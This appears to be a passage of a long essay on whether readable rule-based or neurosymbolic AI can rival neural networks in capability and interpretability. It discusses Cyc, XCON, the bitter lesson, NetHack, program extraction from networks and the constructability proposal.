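Gradient descent can settle on a method that no programmer would have chosen. One of Wentworth's critics observed that one such method would be harder to follow than a programmer's even if somebody wrote it out in Python, so missing names can't be the only reason networks are hard to read.

Byrnes replied that the example was unrepresentative because the one-line program has no unlabelled parameters, and he doesn't believe that an AGI could do anything in the real world without them. He suggested comparing an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. He thought the Python would be less inscrutable, but not hugely so. The critic answered that Python is easier to prove things about, and that software could rewrite it in a more readable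 form without changing what it does. He also guessed that a few hundred lines might be enough for a worse but more readable classifier. Byrnes doubted this, because people can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object. Neither had a real program of this sort to point to, so both were guessing at the size of the difference.

The critic only wanted people to understand the part of an AI that builds its model of the world, and accepted that the model itself would be full of unlabelled parameters. Byrnes pointed out that language models already work this way. Programmers wrote the training procedure and the code that runs the network, and both are legible. Only what the network has learned is obscure. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* that if programmers write facts such as "tires are usually black" into the source code, the code becomes too long for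 anyone to understand. If they leave the facts out, the program has to learn them, and what it learns may not be legible even if the learning procedure is. The critic hoped that people who understood the procedure could limit what it was able to learn, but he had no worked-out example.

### What keeps a name accurate

Some of the best replies to Wentworth concern how a system's parts fit together. One reader granted that a huge diagram isn't very legible but thought a neural network much worse, because the diagram produces its answers by a structured method of inference, which leaves less room for unwanted computations and so less to inspect. Wentworth restated the argument as a thought experiment. Suppose researchers studied an opaque network and discovered that it was carrying out a known method of probabilistic inference on an enormous diagram. They would have made great progress, even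 though the diagram would still be hard to interpret, and people who use such a diagram directly have that knowledge from the start. Wentworth called this a decent argument and partly accepted it, but noted that the diagram and the network, on their own, are both just circuits.

Another reply concerns how engineers make each part. In a self-driving car, they might train one part only to predict the lane's edges. They can check its output against the painted lines, and its training score penalises it for errors. If they instead train all the software together to drive well, the same part might start placing the "edge" a little further from parked lorries because this makes the steering safer, and "lane edge" would no longer be a correct name for its output.

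In a hand-built system, the sprinkler variable could likewise come straight from a sensor on the valve, so everyone would know what it measures. A network trained as a whole might override the sensor when other evidence suggests the sensor is broken. It would then handle broken sensors better, but people would find it hard to tell when the variable reflects the sensor's reading.

This reply adds a point missing from Wentworth's argument, that a name stays accurate when something keeps the part matched to it, such as a sensor, a separate training target or a regular check. Engineers can do this or neglect it in both learned and rule-based systems. The reader who drew the distinction later agreed that if a probabilistic model is itself learned from data, its advantage over a network is mostly one of degree. He also thought that refusing to let the model learn would badly handicap the system.

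One participant proposed a law that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. Someone who works on probabilistic programming replied with three large, useful programs that people can read: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. No single person understands all of any of them, but people wrote them and continue to improve them. Byrnes accepted that the law was exaggerated and offered a weaker one, that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple for AGI.

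The three programs disprove the original law, but they have an easier job than a general AI. RenderMan produces a picture from a description of a scene that already includes the position of every tree, so the programmer decides what "tree" means. An AI with a camera starts from the picture and has to find the trees, so it can be wrong about what "tree" means.

Wentworth conceded that, among systems of the same size, the gap between names and meanings is much worse when a machine generates the system than when people write it. A reader pointed out that this contradicts his title. Byrnes suggested a better title, "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too".

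### Why safety researchers rarely study hybrids

In April 2025 a LessWrong user asked why people working on AI safety don't consider neurosymbolic systems, and gave HOUDINI as an example. This program searches for ways to combine small neural networks using standard programming operations such as "map", which applies a function to every item in a list. To count the dogs in a set of photographs, such a program could map a network called "is_dog" over the photographs and add up the results. Anyone can read how the program combines its networks, but "is_dog" is a name somebody gave to a network, so Wentworth's objection fully applies to it.

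People answering the question cited Wentworth's post. One said that nobody knew of a neurosymbolic design that was meaningfully safer than deep learning, but still thought it a big mistake that alignment researchers had put so little work into finding one. He suspected that the task looked too daunting. Another wondered who would adopt such a design, given how much money companies have committed to the present approach. These reasons explain why the research is scarce, but they don't show that it would fail. The user who asked the question had suggested applying interpretability methods to the small networks inside the hybrid, which is sensible because people have learned to interpret small networks best.

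### Reading networks in 2025 and 2026

Rules lose some of their advantage if researchers can match more of a network's parts with things in the world. One way to make this easier is to train the network to be readable. In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others and seems to do many jobs at once. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models trained so that each neuron has only a few dozen connections. For simple tasks, the researchers could isolate a small circuit that does the whole job. One such task is closing quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit detects the opening mark, records its kind, and copies that information to where the text ends. It still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model. They had less success with more complicated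 behaviour, and much of what these models compute remains unexplained.

Training for readability is also expensive. The essay *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* estimates that useful sparsity takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing for the same result, so a training run that costs $1 million would cost between $100 million and $1 billion. Its author thinks that weak pressure towards sparsity leaves the network about as messy as before and strong pressure severely impairs it, although a setting in between may work.

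Other researchers translate trained networks into programs. RASP is a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Researchers could already turn any RASP program into a transformer, but not the reverse. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports a method that can automatically recover simple, readable code from some trained transformers. The code describes what the network does for inputs of any length. The result concerns transformers that still work on inputs longer than those they were trained on, where one would most expect to find a simple method. A network that has memorised a million facts may not have a short program to recover.

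Goodfire split the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model into simpler pieces. The company reports that it identified algorithms spread over several parts of the model and changed the model's behaviour by editing the pieces, with no further training. Editing a piece with predictable results is better evidence of understanding than giving it a plausible name. But a trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times as large, and the method may not work at that size or may be too expensive.

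Researchers can also find more than one explanation for the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested very small networks that compute logical functions, and found that several explanations of a behaviour could fit equally well by the field's own standards. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could be described as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The two descriptions agree on all four possible inputs, so testing the network's outputs can't decide between them. A node can also stand for something that no human language has a word for, because AI systems and humans use different representations, according to *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a review of the field.

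Drift affects networks as well. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes monitoring what a model learns from each example and blocking the unwanted parts. For example, a model trained on texts in which somebody does arithmetic while talking like a pirate gets better at arithmetic but also starts talking like a pirate. Simply removing the "pirate" part of each update fails, because the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says that other methods can separate the two lessons, but it also lists as an unsolved problem that the meanings of a model's components change during training. A researcher's name for a component could therefore become wrong within days, faster than the town's "tree" did after the drought.

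*A new approach to interpretability*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026 as a reply to Wentworth among others, describes a language called Sutra, whose programs can be turned into neural networks and back. The author wants to verify that program and network behave identically, rather than ask whether the variables have the right names, though he warns that his argument goes beyond what he has demonstrated. Such a check would be valuable because a person could read the program and know that it describes the network. But if the town turned its two pruning rules into a network this way, the network would still send crews to prune roofs, even though it matched the rules perfectly.

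### Testing the names

Written rules are still easier to check in one respect, because a reader can see which claims about the world need testing. The gritting program has six named conditions, one of which is that the road is losing heat. An engineer can bury a thermometer in the road and compare its readings with the program's conclusions. If a condition matches the measurements on each of 300 varied nights, she can be 95% confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time on nights like those. Testing all six conditions this way takes 1,800 comparisons. With a large neural network, she would have to find out whether any part of it corresponds to "losing heat" before she could test that part.

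This advantage shrinks as the number of names grows. The million variables in Byrnes's imaginary Python program would need 300 million comparisons, even if they all had sensible names. At one minute each, that would take one person 2,500 years of work. Instruments could automate much of this for variables like temperature, but hardly any of it for a variable called "trustworthy" or "in pain". Because the world changes while the rules stay the same, the town would also have to repeat the tests from time to time, or it would learn about the planted roofs only when its pruning crews reported them.

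## Whether written rules can cover enough of the world

The gritting program tests only six named conditions because it deals only with roads in winter. A general AI would have to cope with weddings, tax returns, horses and anything else people might mention to it. The fourth premise is that written rules can cover enough of this for general intelligence. Even a simple rule shows why covering that much is hard.

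### Birds fly

About 60 of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species can't fly, so the rule "if something is a bird, it can fly" is right for more than 99% of species. A programmer could add penguins, ostriches, kiwis and the rest as exceptions in an afternoon.

People usually ask whether a particular bird can fly, and the rule that birds fly is wrong about newly hatched chicks, gulls covered in oil, parrots in small cages and dead birds. A pigeon with a broken wing can't fly until the wing heals, and may not fly even then if it heals crooked. Whether a chicken that flutters onto a fence can fly depends on why someone is asking. For example, a farmer deciding how high to build the fence should assume that it can.

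Nobody can list in advance everything that might stop an ordinary rule from applying, a difficulty the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem. In strict logic, the rule that birds can fly would need exceptions for penguins, injured birds, caged birds, and so on. A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird could then not conclude that Tweety can fly, because Tweety might be injured.

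Default rules partly solve the problem of exceptions. They let a program conclude that a bird called Tweety can fly as long as nothing it knows implies otherwise, and withdraw the conclusion if it later learns that Tweety is a penguin. But defaults can conflict. Suppose that, by default, swifts fly nearly all day and caged birds hardly fly at all. Neither rule is more specific than the other, so someone has to anticipate the case of a caged swift and write a further rule for it.

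Almost everything in Cyc, Lenat's attempt to write down common sense, is true only by default. At first his team attached a number to each assertion to show how certain it was. Lenat (1995) explains in *CYC* that people then start adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule narrowly beat another, which becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team switched to statements such as "A is less likely than B" and recorded the contexts in which each assertion holds. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery.

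### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. Knowledge they can't put into words is called tacit. For example, people recognise a friend's face at once but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out of a crowd.

Some tacit knowledge is easy to state once somebody notices it. Lenat's examples are that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave these facts out because every reader already knows them. To find them, Cyc's staff studied ordinary sentences and asked what the writer had taken for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse. The staff derived the rules that horses have heads and barns don't,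 then generalised the first to "animals have heads".

Written rules could easily miss something. According to a 2001 article by the journalist Clive Thompson, Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add that a statue has to keep roughly its shape.

Other tacit knowledge may not fit into sentences. Lenat and Marcus concede that what a cat looks like, or how to use a can opener, may be impossible to express, even in English. An AI that needs this knowledge would have to get it another way, which in practice means learning from pictures or by doing.

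Rare situations also increase the number of rules needed for broad coverage. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 billion kinds of situation and each needs its own rule. Suppose the second most common kind occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on, roughly as word frequencies do. Rules for the 1,000 most common kinds would then cover 32% of what happens, a million rules would cover 61%, and a billion would cover 90%. Each thousandfold increase in the number of rules adds only about 29 percentage points.

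A good general rule can replace a great many specific ones. Lenat's team gave Cyc the biologists' family tree and a single rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is a branch of the other. Cyc can then work out that a moose is not a mouse without storing a separate rule for every pair of living things, which would have taken on the order of a hundred million rules for the 10,000 most common kinds. Lenat and Marcus say that generalisations like this cut the work from a trillion hours to a few million. The method works best where things fall into neat categories, as in biological classification, and doesn't help much with exceptions such as pigeons whose wings have healed crooked.

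### Expressive logic is slow

The gritting rules use a simple logic in which every statement is either true or false and has no internal parts. Four yes-or-no facts have 16 combinations, and a program can check them all. With 300 facts, there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Good programs can usually avoid checking most of them, but nobody knows a method that always can.

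This logic is also too weak for everyday statements. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" look alike, but Swedes all have the same king and don't all have the same mother. Expressing the difference requires a logic with variables and words such as "every" and "there is", called first-order logic. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether a statement follows from a set of first-order premises. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the statement follows, but it may never end if the statement doesn't.

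This is a problem for default rules. Before concluding that Tweety can fly, the program has to establish that "Tweety can't fly" does *not* follow from what it knows, and when it doesn't follow, the program's search may never end.

Lenat and Marcus argue that a trustworthy general AI needs an even richer language, because people constantly talk about what others believe and want. For example, someone might say that one government hopes another will worry about a third. Cyc's language can express such statements, but no mechanical procedure can find every valid conclusion in a logic this rich, even with unlimited time. Lenat's team therefore gave up completeness, so Cyc may miss some conclusions that follow from its knowledge.

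It also had to be fast. If 100 rules can apply at each step of an argument, there are 10^20 possible arguments of ten steps. A computer checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to go through them. If it can narrow the choice to three rules at each step, only 59,049 arguments are left.

Cyc gets its speed from more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each handling one kind of problem. For example, one stores in advance everything that follows from chains of "is located in", so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without working through dozens of links. Another solves quadratic equations. When Cyc is too slow at a new job, its staff ask human experts how they solve such problems faster, and often write another reasoner. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort, but it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. The team turned it off about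 ten years before Lenat and Marcus wrote their paper, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

This was sensible engineering, but it makes Cyc harder to check. An auditor has to trust 1,100 pieces of code as well as the rules. And if the program stops searching after a second, its trace will omit any exception it would have found with more time.

### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas formed to counter Japan's large investment in AI. Wolfram recalls that people expected it to take a few thousand person-years. Lenat planned to have people write about a million assertions by hand, which would give Cyc enough knowledge to start reading and learning by itself in the mid-1990s. He later wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had known they were unlikely to succeed but saw no alternative.

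By 1995 the team had put in about a hundred person-years and written roughly a million assertions about 100,000 concepts. Lenat reported that Cyc was approaching the point where it could start learning, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he predicted 100 million assertions by 2007. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that the people behind the project considered it ready for commercial use.

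Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay *Cyc* puts the project's total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. That is about eight minutes and $7 per rule, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. The cost per assertion fell about sevenfold after 2015, but by then many new assertions may have been business rules that customers had already written down. Lenat had expected a much larger fall, because a program that learned by reading would have needed hardly any human labour.

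Cyc had paying customers. At the Cleveland Clinic, researchers typed questions in English about heart patients, and Cyc turned them into database queries. Lenat said in 2019 that this had required 120,000 new assertions, only about 0.5% of the collection, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the questions were already there. If so, general knowledge written for no particular purpose was useful in a hospital, which is the best evidence in Cyc's favour. But the figures come from Cyc's creator, and they don't show that a conventional database system would have done worse. Other customers included a bank that used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, and American government agencies that used it to organise information about terrorists.

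People who know Cyc well disagree about it. Liu calls it a failure and finds no evidence that it has general intelligence. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Marcus, who helped Lenat with his last paper, considers it "neither a success nor a failure, but somewhere in between", and thinks machines still need the common sense Lenat was trying to give them. He quotes Ken Forbus, whose group at Northwestern University has used Cyc's representations for decades, as saying that Cyc was the first demonstration that symbolic methods could capture significant portions of common sense.

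Part of the disagreement persists because outsiders can't examine Cyc, the best-known system built on rules that people can read. Cycorp, the company that owns it, stopped distributing a free partial version in 2017 and has never published a systematic evaluation. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's secrecy may be why other researchers never took up its approach.

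A defender of the fourth premise could say that $200 million over forty years is too little for a fair test. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4, a single language model, cost more than $100 million. But Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp tried larger teams, total productivity usually fell because the work lost coherence. More money might have bought more computing power, but apparently not more good rules per year. Cyc's history shows that one capable and patient team, working roughly as the strong version of the argument recommends, failed to write down enough common sense, though it doesn't prove that nobody ever could.

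### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Most of Cyc's common-sense knowledge stays true over time. For example, people will still have to be awake to eat fifty years from now, whereas the rules of a business can change every week.

XCON was one of the most successful commercial expert systems. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built it for Digital Equipment Corporation, which sold computers in many combinations of parts. XCON checked that each order was complete, added missing items such as cables, and worked out where each part should go. The company began using it in 1980, when XCON had fewer than a thousand rules, and later estimated that it saved about $40 million a year.

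Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (1987) that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly 12 rules every working day. The system still performed well but was getting harder to change, so the company was rewriting it in a new language with a stricter structure.

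XCON had nearly ideal conditions for written rules. The company designed the parts itself, so some engineer knew how each one fitted, and mistakes showed up as soon as someone tried to assemble the machine. For work like this, rules were worth their cost. But if a general AI had ten million rules and only 1% of them changed each year, people would still have to correct 400 rules every working day and check that each correction fitted with the other rules.

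### The bitter lesson

In "The bitter lesson", Sutton generalises from several such histories. He argues that hand-built knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then stalls, while search and learning keep improving as computers get faster. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones. Similarly, in computer vision, networks that learned from pictures replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

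One of Sutton's main examples is harder to place in the dispute about rules. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by searching about 200 million positions a second. Sutton counts this as a defeat for researchers who wanted programs to understand chess as people do. But Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, classes Deep Blue as an expert system that used rules and logic, and says people can understand why such a program chooses its moves. People wrote its search procedure and designed thousands of the features it used to judge a position.

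Sutton's lesson therefore counts against large stores of human knowledge like Cyc's, and much less against short explicit programs that search. A supporter of readable AI could accept the lesson and try to write such a program for the whole world. But Deep Blue could work out exactly what each move would lead to because it had the rules of chess. A program deciding whether to apologise to a colleague has no such rules. It would need a model of people, which somebody would have to write or the program would have to learn.

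In *CYC*, Lenat compared the sentences "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence". "They" means the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. He wrote that statistics could not resolve such questions, but that anyone who knew a few things about police and demonstrators could do so easily. Researchers later turned sentences of this kind into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), by Vid Kocijan, Ernest Davis, Marcus and colleagues, reports that language models were getting more than 90% of its questions right by 2019. Lenat may have been right that the answers depend on knowledge about the world, but programs could learn enough of it from text without anyone writing it as rules.

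### Could people have found the rules anyway?

In 2023, a writer on LessWrong argued that a more readable alternative to large neural networks probably doesn't exist. All the general intelligence we know of, in animals and machines, comes from huge numbers of simple connected units. Specialists spent many years designing separate systems for translation, speech and images, but networks that a student could put together overtook them. He also argued that networks are hard to read mainly because of what they have learned. Any model that predicts human writing as well as GPT-4 has to represent an enormous range of subjects, so he expected it to be hard to understand at first, however its designers built it.

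Some of his readers thought the evidence from animals was weak. Evolution works by small changes, so it would probably produce networks whether or not a better design exists. Engineers also build cars with wheels, even though animals move on legs.

Others pointed out that researchers who interpret networks assume there is an understandable method inside, and that if one exists, people could in principle have written it themselves. The writer replied that even when a program can be converted into a readable form, people may be unable to find it in that form. For example, many networks consist of units that are either off or pass on a weighted sum. Once we know which units are on, a simple formula gives the output, so a decision tree could check each unit in turn and end at the right formula. A network with three such units needs at most 8 end points, but one with 300 might need up to 2^300.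 He wrote that a program that tried to learn such a tree directly from examples might take far too long to be practical.

One reader accepted this for programs that learn decision trees but not for people who write them by hand. A program learning from scratch to judge chess positions with a decision tree might take just as long, but programmers had written what amounted to such trees themselves, and they worked well. He thought hand-built general AI would be slower to develop than neural networks, but not hopelessly so. Researchers had neglected it partly because networks gave quicker results. He mainly expected it to succeed in a world where people had abandoned neural networks, which makes his prediction hard to test.

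The reply is fair about neglect, since a field that loses its funding and students will also stop producing results. But by his own account, hand-built systems need more understanding of the problem, and the record of Cyc suggests that people acquire this understanding slowly. The chess example also doesn't answer the writer's view that intelligence is largely the ability to adapt to an unfamiliar field, because nobody can write the rules for a field before knowing what it is.

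Azerbayev (2022) states the underlying question as the "legibility hypothesis", that the algorithm for general intelligence in the human genome is legible enough for people to work out and rebuild. In his dialogue about it, a character named Gottfried puts the probability that people could build something equivalent from first principles at 95%. He points out that a single programmer wrote the original Python interpreter, a complex program of about one megabyte, and that the whole genome is only about two gigabytes, of which a small part concerns intelligence. Another character, Edmund, puts the probability at 1%, arguing that evolution, unlike human programmers, had no reason to prefer programs that people can understand.

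The size of the genome is a good reason to think that the recipe for a learner could be fairly short, but not that what the learner ends up knowing could be short too. A newborn has the whole genome and doesn't know that a melted statue is no longer a statue. If Gottfried is right, people might one day write a readable program that learns as children do, but they would still face Byrnes's problem of reading what it had learned.

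### Chess and NetHack

Defenders of rules also point to the chess program Stockfish, which gained some 700 rating points before it adopted a neural network in 2020, while its code stayed about the same length. A player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score less than 2% against that opponent. Stockfish's improvement suggests that engineers can make a rule-based program much better by replacing its rules with better ones, without adding more and more exceptions.

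Even so, the network made Stockfish stronger again, and it quickly became the main way the program judged positions. In version 16.1, released in 2024, the developers removed their hand-written method of judging positions but kept the hand-written search. The early networks had learned partly from the older code's judgements, so that code was clearly good, but the networks judged positions better.

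Rules won more clearly in NetHack, a computer game set in a dungeon that is different every time. Players need to plan over thousands of moves and know how hundreds of monsters and objects behave. At a contest in 2021, hand-written programs beat neural ones by a large margin, although none came close to finishing the game. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), Ulyana Piterbarg, Lerrel Pinto and Rob Fergus reported a more than fourfold gap in median score. They trained networks on games played by the winning program and more than doubled the previous best score for that kind of training, but the networks still fell short of the program they imitated. They concluded that larger networks and more data alone wouldn't close the gap. In 2024, Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues raised the best neural score for one type of character from about 5,000 points to more than 10,000 by preventing the network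 from forgetting what it had already learned.

NetHack illustrates when rules work. Its source code determines everything that can happen in the game, and its players have been writing down what they know for decades. The programmers who won the contest could put this knowledge straight into their code, while the networks had to learn much of it by losing games. The real world has no published source code, and people, unlike NetHack's monsters, can change their habits when somebody learns to predict them.

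### Learned systems in 2026

Sublime argued in January 2024 that deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI because of their inherent limits. He expects an AGI to adapt to new situations, reason with common sense and remember earlier problems. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a network that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat top players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races and couldn't cope with unfamiliar maps, which even beginners handle easily.

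Later results have weakened the claim about adapting to new problems. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles that show a few coloured grids before and after a change. The person or program taking the test has to work out the unfamiliar rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Hand-written methods once did comparatively well on such puzzles. In 2020, a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations won a contest on an earlier, easier version by solving about a fifth of the puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, reported that learned systems' scores on it rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

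Critics can no longer cite low scores on such puzzles as proof that networks can't reason about new problems. The results don't refute all of Sublime's claims, since a small grid with one right answer doesn't test long-term memory or common sense about people. But supporters of written rules, who could once say that both approaches fell short of general reasoning, now have to explain why a method that has fallen behind on most broad tests would do better in the long run.

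Advocates of written rules can still say that a high score doesn't make a system trustworthy. A system that scores 92.5% on 120 puzzles gets about nine wrong, and the score doesn't show which nine. Written rules have an advantage only where they cover the subject well. A program that has no rule for a situation can report that none applies, and a person can then take over. But a program that has only the rule "birds fly" will conclude that a penguin flies, and it will give no warning.

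## Having learned systems write the rules

If a program concludes that penguins can fly, a person can add an exception. A language model could add that exception and others for ostriches, kiwis and caged parrots within a minute, whereas Cyc's staff took about eight minutes per rule. The model's speed is the main attraction of the weak version of the argument, in which a learned system writes the rules and people use only the readable result. The slow part then becomes checking whether the rules are right.

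### A program built from small changes

Segerie and Gédéon's proposal, constructability, borrows the working methods of a software company:

1. Engineers start with a short program in plain code, which may do its job badly.
2. A language model proposes one change as a pull request, which lists the exact lines to add or remove and waits for approval.
3. Automatic tests run the changed program, first in a simulation. A dishwashing robot can then break its plates in an imaginary kitchen.
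4. Models and people review the change, and reject it if the code is unclear.
5. After many rounds, people audit the whole program and put only that program to use. The language model stays inside the laboratory.

A pull request changes a few lines of code for a stated purpose, while gradient descent changes a network's weights without recording why. Learned systems could, for example, write pull requests to improve a program that plays the board game Go. An existing Go network would identify the move that lost a game, one language model would explain why another move was better, and a second language model would turn that explanation into code.

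Segerie and Gédéon prefer many narrow programs that work together, such as one for washing dishes and one for walking the dog, over a single general program built this way. They think a fully autonomous AGI would be too dangerous even if people could read it.

They estimate the size of the job by imagining someone who learns one new concept every minute for 20 years, without sleeping. That person would learn about 10 million concepts (60 × 24 × 365 × 20 = 10.5 million). At ten lines of code per concept, the program would have 100 million lines, which they say is about as many as Apple's macOS. The number of concepts seems high, but ten lines each is optimistic, as their own prototype shows.

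The prototype recognises flowers in photographs. Claude drew up a graph of how visible parts combine. In one part, a construction company's details and a safety warning make up a posted sign, which suggests a temporary fence. A flower head is petals around a central disk. Segerie and Gédéon used an existing program to cut pictures into pieces, then trained one small network to recognise petals and another to recognise disks. A network built on these two recognised flower heads with 85% accuracy.

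On a test set in which half the pictures belonged to the chosen flower class, the full system got 76% right, though a reader's quotation from the post gives 79%. An ordinary network got 92%, so at 76% the prototype made three times as many mistakes. "Petal" in the prototype is also the name of a trained network, not a definition written in code, so Wentworth's objection to names applies to it.

Segerie and Gédéon themselves say the main open question is whether general, human-like performance requires densely connected networks or whether something more modular could match them. They are encouraged by a study that extracted chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero network and taught them to grandmasters. But the grandmasters already recognised chess patterns and learned the concepts from example positions, so nobody had to write the concepts as code.

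A reader of the post suggested trying the method on text by rebuilding a small model that writes children's stories, then changing the code so that child and parent characters reliably treat each other in a chosen way. This would be a better test than flowers because it would show whether people could use the readable code to control behaviour.

### Instructions for an intern

Some developers would keep the language model running and make the instructions around it readable. *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, from the AI company Conjecture, describes "cognitive software" for tasks that a manager could write down on paper for an intern but nobody can yet express in ordinary code. Conjecture has designed a programming language for this called CTAC, in which a single line can prompt a language model for a random fluffy mammal and store the answer.

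In a language like this, the town could write "if the forecaster's note sounds worried, phone the foreman". Anyone can read the instruction, and the trace will show whether the program phoned. But a language model classifies each note as worried or not, so the judgement most likely to go wrong is still made inside the network.

Conjecture's approach to learning takes inspiration from Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 played Minecraft. GPT-4 wrote a short program for each new skill and reused these programs in later ones. Voyager stored what it learned as code instead of changing GPT-4's weights. People can check such code before it runs, stop it while it runs, or study the trace afterwards. Segerie and Gédéon also admire Voyager, but would check the entire collection of skills before using it and remove skills such as fighting humans.

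Conjecture points out that Voyager's code got worse as it grew. Some skills had sensible names, such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", but others were called "catchFiveFishSafely" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would have written one mining skill that took the kind and number of ores as inputs. Each of Voyager's programs was short enough to read, but a library that gains a new program for every quantity soon becomes too repetitive to check.

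The company hopes to prevent this with better languages and automatic measures of complexity, but its essay is a plan and reports no tests of them. Conjecture also accepts that code is poorly suited to expressing some things, such as a writing style, and would teach those to the network directly.

### Getting a program out of a network

Researchers can train a network on a task and then try to recover a program from its weights, instead of asking a model to write code. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a system that automates this approach for small tasks.

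One of the tasks is adding binary numbers. The network reads one pair of digits at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. The researchers recorded 10,000 of these memory states and found that they fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two yes-or-no facts, in this case the digit to write and the carry. MIPS made a table of how the incoming digits move the network from one cluster to another, then looked for short formulas that fitted the table. It found these:

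- new digit = 1 if an odd number of the carry and the two incoming digits are 1, otherwise 0
- new carry = 1 if the carry and the two incoming digits add up to more than 1, otherwise 0

The extracted program does column addition in base two, which the network had learned from examples alone. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. Because the proof is about the program, users don't have to trust the network it came from.

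Extracted code can also be as hard to understand as weights. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, MIPS produced a program full of constants such as 198, −11 and 483 when run without its simplifying steps. With those steps, it produced a program that stores five numbers and adds them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote code directly from examples, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't, so together they solved 43. However, the researchers had dropped every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, and the remaining tasks were tiny. MIPS also failed when a network stored information as a continuous quantity instead of a few distinct states, as some networks did when finding the most frequent number in a list.

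Language models can now do some of this extraction. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, gave two models the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout and the game's rules. The models weren't allowed to run the network. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

This network was easy to translate because GPT-6 Astra had written its weights directly from a plan for playing the game, and had set only 815 of the 20,486 weights to nonzero values. The researchers also trained networks in the usual way on three new games. From the trained networks' weights, Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly failed to work out how the games worked.

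Astra had similar trouble when it had to write the weights of a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its networks averaged 50% accuracy. A simple program that compares each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82%, and a trained network of the same size scored 97%. Goworek and colleagues conclude that models write weights best when there is a program to translate. A short rule is enough to play Breakout quite well: move the paddle to where the ball will land. Nobody has a comparably short rule for recognising a handwritten 9, and Segerie and Gédéon lacked one for petals.

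Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, concedes that extracting knowledge from a large language model is daunting, "if not impossible". He recommends starting earlier, with a repeated cycle in which engineers train a network a little, extract rules from small parts of it, let experts question and revise them, put the revised rules back into the network and train it further. Rules learned on one task could also help with others. For example, a system might learn from towers of blocks that if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C. It could then apply the same rule to numbers.

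The standard measure of extracted rules is fidelity, the percentage of cases in which they give the same answer as the network. Fidelity doesn't measure whether the network is right. Suppose a network is trained only on British garden birds and classifies all of them as able to fly. The extracted rule "all birds fly" has perfect fidelity on those birds. D'Avila Garcez values such rules' applicability beyond the training data, but applying this one more widely gives the wrong answer for penguins.

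### Repairing rules with examples

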